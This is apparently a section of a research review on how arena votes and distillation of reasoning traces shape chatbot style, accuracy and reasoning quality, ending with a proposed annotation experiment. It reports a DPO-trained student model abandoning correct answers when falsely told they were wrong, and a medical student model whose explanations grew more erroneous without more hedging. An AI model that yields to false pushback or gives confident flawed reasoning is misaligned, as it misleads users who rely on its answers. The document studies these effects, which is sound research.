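There is less evidence on confident tone. The French project's paper, *compar:IA* (2026), names it as a possible source of bias, but Zilinskas and colleagues didn't include it among their features. Tone is also hard to measure. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), annotators reached only fair to moderate agreement on how certain a model's wording sounded.

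#### Retraining on arena votes

In the second stage of *RSI Arena*, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its chatbot and had three days to improve it. With scores adjusted for style, eight of the ten chatbots moved closer to NVIDIA's own chatbot, which was built from the same base model. The median gain was 28 points, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes.

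The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, going from 207 points behind NVIDIA's to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The style adjustment may not fully correct for extremely short answers. But length doesn't explain every result, since another chatbot gained 98 points without writing more, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and kept its place.

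Capability scores barely changed, and the changes weren't clearly related to gains in human ratings. The experiment can't show how much the votes contributed, because the agents could also use other data and none retrained its chatbot without the votes.

### What models copy from reasoning traces

The most detailed evidence on whether models inherit a reasoning style comes from distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate reasoning traces written by a "teacher" model. Every word of the trace is a training target, whereas a preference label records only which reply the rater preferred, so style may transfer more easily through distillation than through preference training.

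#### Backtracking in chemistry

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. The teacher, Kimi K3, wrote traces for 40,000 reactions. The researchers measured backtracking by counting phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider".

| Source of traces | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens | Traces with at least one |
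|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B before training | 11.9 | 100% |
| Kimi K3's training traces | 0.23 | 10.6% |
| Qwen3 8B after imitating them | 0.27 | 12.6% |
| The same model after self-training and DPO | 0.33 | 14.6% |

The student adopted the teacher's style almost exactly but learned the chemistry less completely. Imitation raised its accuracy from 1.2% to 31.0%, and further training on its own answers raised it to 42.8%, compared with 57.4% for the teacher. A stronger student, Qwen3.8 27B, reached 79.0% after imitating the same traces, so the smaller one had not learned everything that could be learned from them.

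Kimi K3 may have backtracked so little because the researchers showed it the correct product and asked for a concise trace. The phrase count is also a poor measure of real reconsideration, since it includes "instead" and "rather than", which don't necessarily indicate a change of mind. But this flaw can't explain a drop of more than 40-fold. When the researchers told the student to consider alternatives, its backtracking rate rose from 0.27 to 0.66, but its accuracy didn't improve.

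#### Correct and incorrect traces in mathematics

Training a language model on reasoning traces with wrong final answers can improve it almost as much as training it on traces with right ones. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 traces for each of 3,000 maths problems. They trained one set of student models on the 22,222 traces with correct answers and another on the 25,778 with incorrect answers. On new maths tests, the students trained on incorrect answers were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct answers, and their improvement over the untrained models was 94.7% as large.

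Yu and colleagues propose the Behavioral Hypothesis, which holds that student models mainly learn to organise knowledge they already have into sustained, step-by-step reasoning. In support, they report that students still improved on new tests after training only on problems they could already solve. One 4-billion-parameter student trained on incorrect traces also gained 21.5 percentage points in accuracy on the problems those traces had got wrong, so it hadn't simply memorised the wrong answers.

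A trace with a wrong answer may have only one bad step, so the experiment doesn't show that training on nonsense would work equally well. The incorrect traces also probably came more often from hard problems, which may make better training material. Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) found in *NaturalThoughts* that student models learned more per example from difficult questions requiring varied reasoning strategies than from randomly chosen ones.

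A more direct test of style would keep the answers fixed and change only the reasoning. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) replaced a teacher's reasoning with text in the style of the student's own model family. Scores on two coding tests rose from 64.6% to 68.3% and from 52.4% to 59.5%. But Wang trained only one student on each version, and on the first test the score of the student trained on the original reasoning varied between 34% and 66% during training. The small difference in final scores is therefore weak evidence for either style.

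#### Better answers with worse reasoning in medicine

Yu and colleagues scored only their student models' final answers, which can improve while the written reasoning gets worse. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, where they trained Qwen3 8B on a DeepSeek model's traces for medical exam questions. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1% when they took the most common of 64 answers to each question, and from 72.9% to 76.3% with one answer per question.

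An AI judge checked each reasoning step separately, with instructions to ignore its tone and fluency. It flagged factual errors in 30.6% of the student's steps before training and 50.3% afterwards, compared with 17.3% of the teacher's. Two clinical experts also labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. One found errors in 22.8% of the student's steps before training and 35.8% afterwards, and the other found 23.7% and 36.6%. Both experts found lower error rates than the judge, which suggests that the judge was too strict, but their labels confirm the increase.

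Selecting traces with correct answers wouldn't remove the problem. On 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, flagged steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. On one of these questions, the trained student confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

Rewriting the steps in a different tone did not remove the increase, so style doesn't explain it. The amount of hedging hardly changed, so readers would have no obvious warning. Part of the increase came from the 4.3% of training traces that the teacher had written after seeing the correct option. A student trained without those traces had an increase of 11.8 percentage points instead of 16.0 on the same questions.

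The effect depended on the task and the student model. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions with short explanations, the share of flagged steps fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.6%. On the medical questions, a weaker student, Mistral 7B, improved in both answers and reasoning.

### How the trace studies fit together

Imitation seems to pass on the form of reasoning more reliably than the knowledge needed to make each step true. In mathematics, a student model can apply step-by-step habits to facts it already knows, so even flawed examples help. A medical explanation requires many facts that can be wrong even when the final answer is right, and a student can imitate an expert's explanation without knowing them. The stronger chemistry student's much higher accuracy also fits this account, although the researchers checked only its answers, not its steps.

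The maths and medical results are therefore compatible. A student model can give better answers after training on incorrect traces, and its written reasoning can get worse even when the traces are mostly correct. Yu and colleagues' student models might have developed a similar problem, but nobody checked their individual reasoning steps.

People tend to trust reasoning when they agree with its answer. A rater who recognises the right diagnosis may overlook errors in the explanation, and a preference label for that reply would reward those errors too.

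These studies provide only indirect evidence about human preference data from conversations. Models wrote the traces, which were checked for correctness against answer keys or by programs, and nearly all the training examples were single questions. The chemistry team used DPO, but its preference pairs came from correct and incorrect predictions rather than human comparisons of replies.

### Tests with more than one turn

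The French arena data offers the most direct evidence on human judgements, because 15,552 of the votes came after at least two user messages. In single-turn conversations, one standard deviation more bold text went with 15.8% higher odds of winning. In multi-turn conversations, this fell to 3.1%. The associations for other features fell much less, from 10.9% to 7.7% for length and from 16.2% to 13.7% for varied vocabulary.

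People may rely less on appearance as they learn more about each chatbot, but Zilinskas and colleagues didn't assign users to short or long conversations, so those who continued may have had different tasks or read more carefully. The researchers also counted bold text across all the replies so far, and some of that text may have been off the screen by the time of the vote. But they counted length the same way, and its association with winning fell far less than that of bold text.

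In the chemistry study's two-turn test, researchers told the trained student model that its first answer was wrong, whether or not it was. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, this lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points when the student had been trained to imitate the teacher, 4.1 points after self-training and 9.2 points after DPO. The student abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones.

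DPO made the student more accurate on the first turn but easier to talk out of a right answer on the second. The loss of backtracking may have contributed, but the experiment can't show this without a comparable student that kept backtracking. The software also removed the reasoning trace before the second turn, so the student couldn't reread it.

*CONVODRIFT* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating style. It contains 15,727 model-written conversations in which a user repeatedly asks for changes to an email, a post or a similar text. The dataset pairs an early version of the text with a later one meant to say the same thing in a more casual or formal tone, and labels the preferred version for each of five invented personas, such as one that values warmth. The data could help models learn people's tastes in tone, but the preferences don't come from real users,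 and neither version is meant to be wrong.

### A two-by-two test within a conversation

To separate the effects of style and correctness, researchers could write four replies to the baker's third message.

| | Plain | Elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Two sentences, with shaping at six in the evening | Six steps and a self-correction, with shaping at six in the evening |
| **Incorrect** | Two sentences, with shaping at ten in the morning | Six steps and a self-correction, with shaping at ten in the morning |

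Annotators would compare these replies in pairs. If C is 1 for a correct reply and E is 1 for an elaborate one, and both are otherwise 0, the reply's score is

r = αC + βE + γCE.

α measures how strongly annotators prefer the correct reply when both replies are plain, and β measures how strongly they prefer elaborate reasoning when both are wrong. If γ is negative, elaborate reasoning makes the correct reply harder to tell from the incorrect one. For example, if annotators choose the correct reply 80% of the time when both are plain but 65% of the time when both are elaborate, then α is 1.39, α + γ is 0.62, and γ is −0.77.

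Palta and colleagues' experiment already has this structure for single questions, but with an argument for the answer instead of elaborate reasoning. On their five-point scale, γ was −0.73 for Social IQA and −0.89 for CommonsenseQA. A conversation could make the effect stronger, because annotators have to remember the baker's working hours to spot the mistake. It could also make the effect weaker, if the effect follows the same pattern as the association with bold text.

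Existing tests of reward models cover parts of this design. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test that lengthens correct maths answers while keeping them correct. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects single-turn votes in which people rejected a reply that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that always preferred the shorter reply would get all of these cases right, but that preference wouldn't help in a two-by-two test when both replies were equally long.

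Researchers could vary how many turns separate the baker's working hours from the final reply. They would also need a long reply with no steps or self-correction to separate the effect of layout from that of length. Each annotator should see only one comparison from each conversation, except for a few exact repeats in a later session to measure self-consistency.

Researchers could then use the same replies to test what a model learns from the labels. They would train one model on annotators' choices between plain replies and another on their choices among all four types. Both models would answer new users whose earlier messages contain a decisive fact. If the second model wrote more steps than the first but missed that fact just as often, it would have learned the style of reasoning without getting better at using earlier messages.
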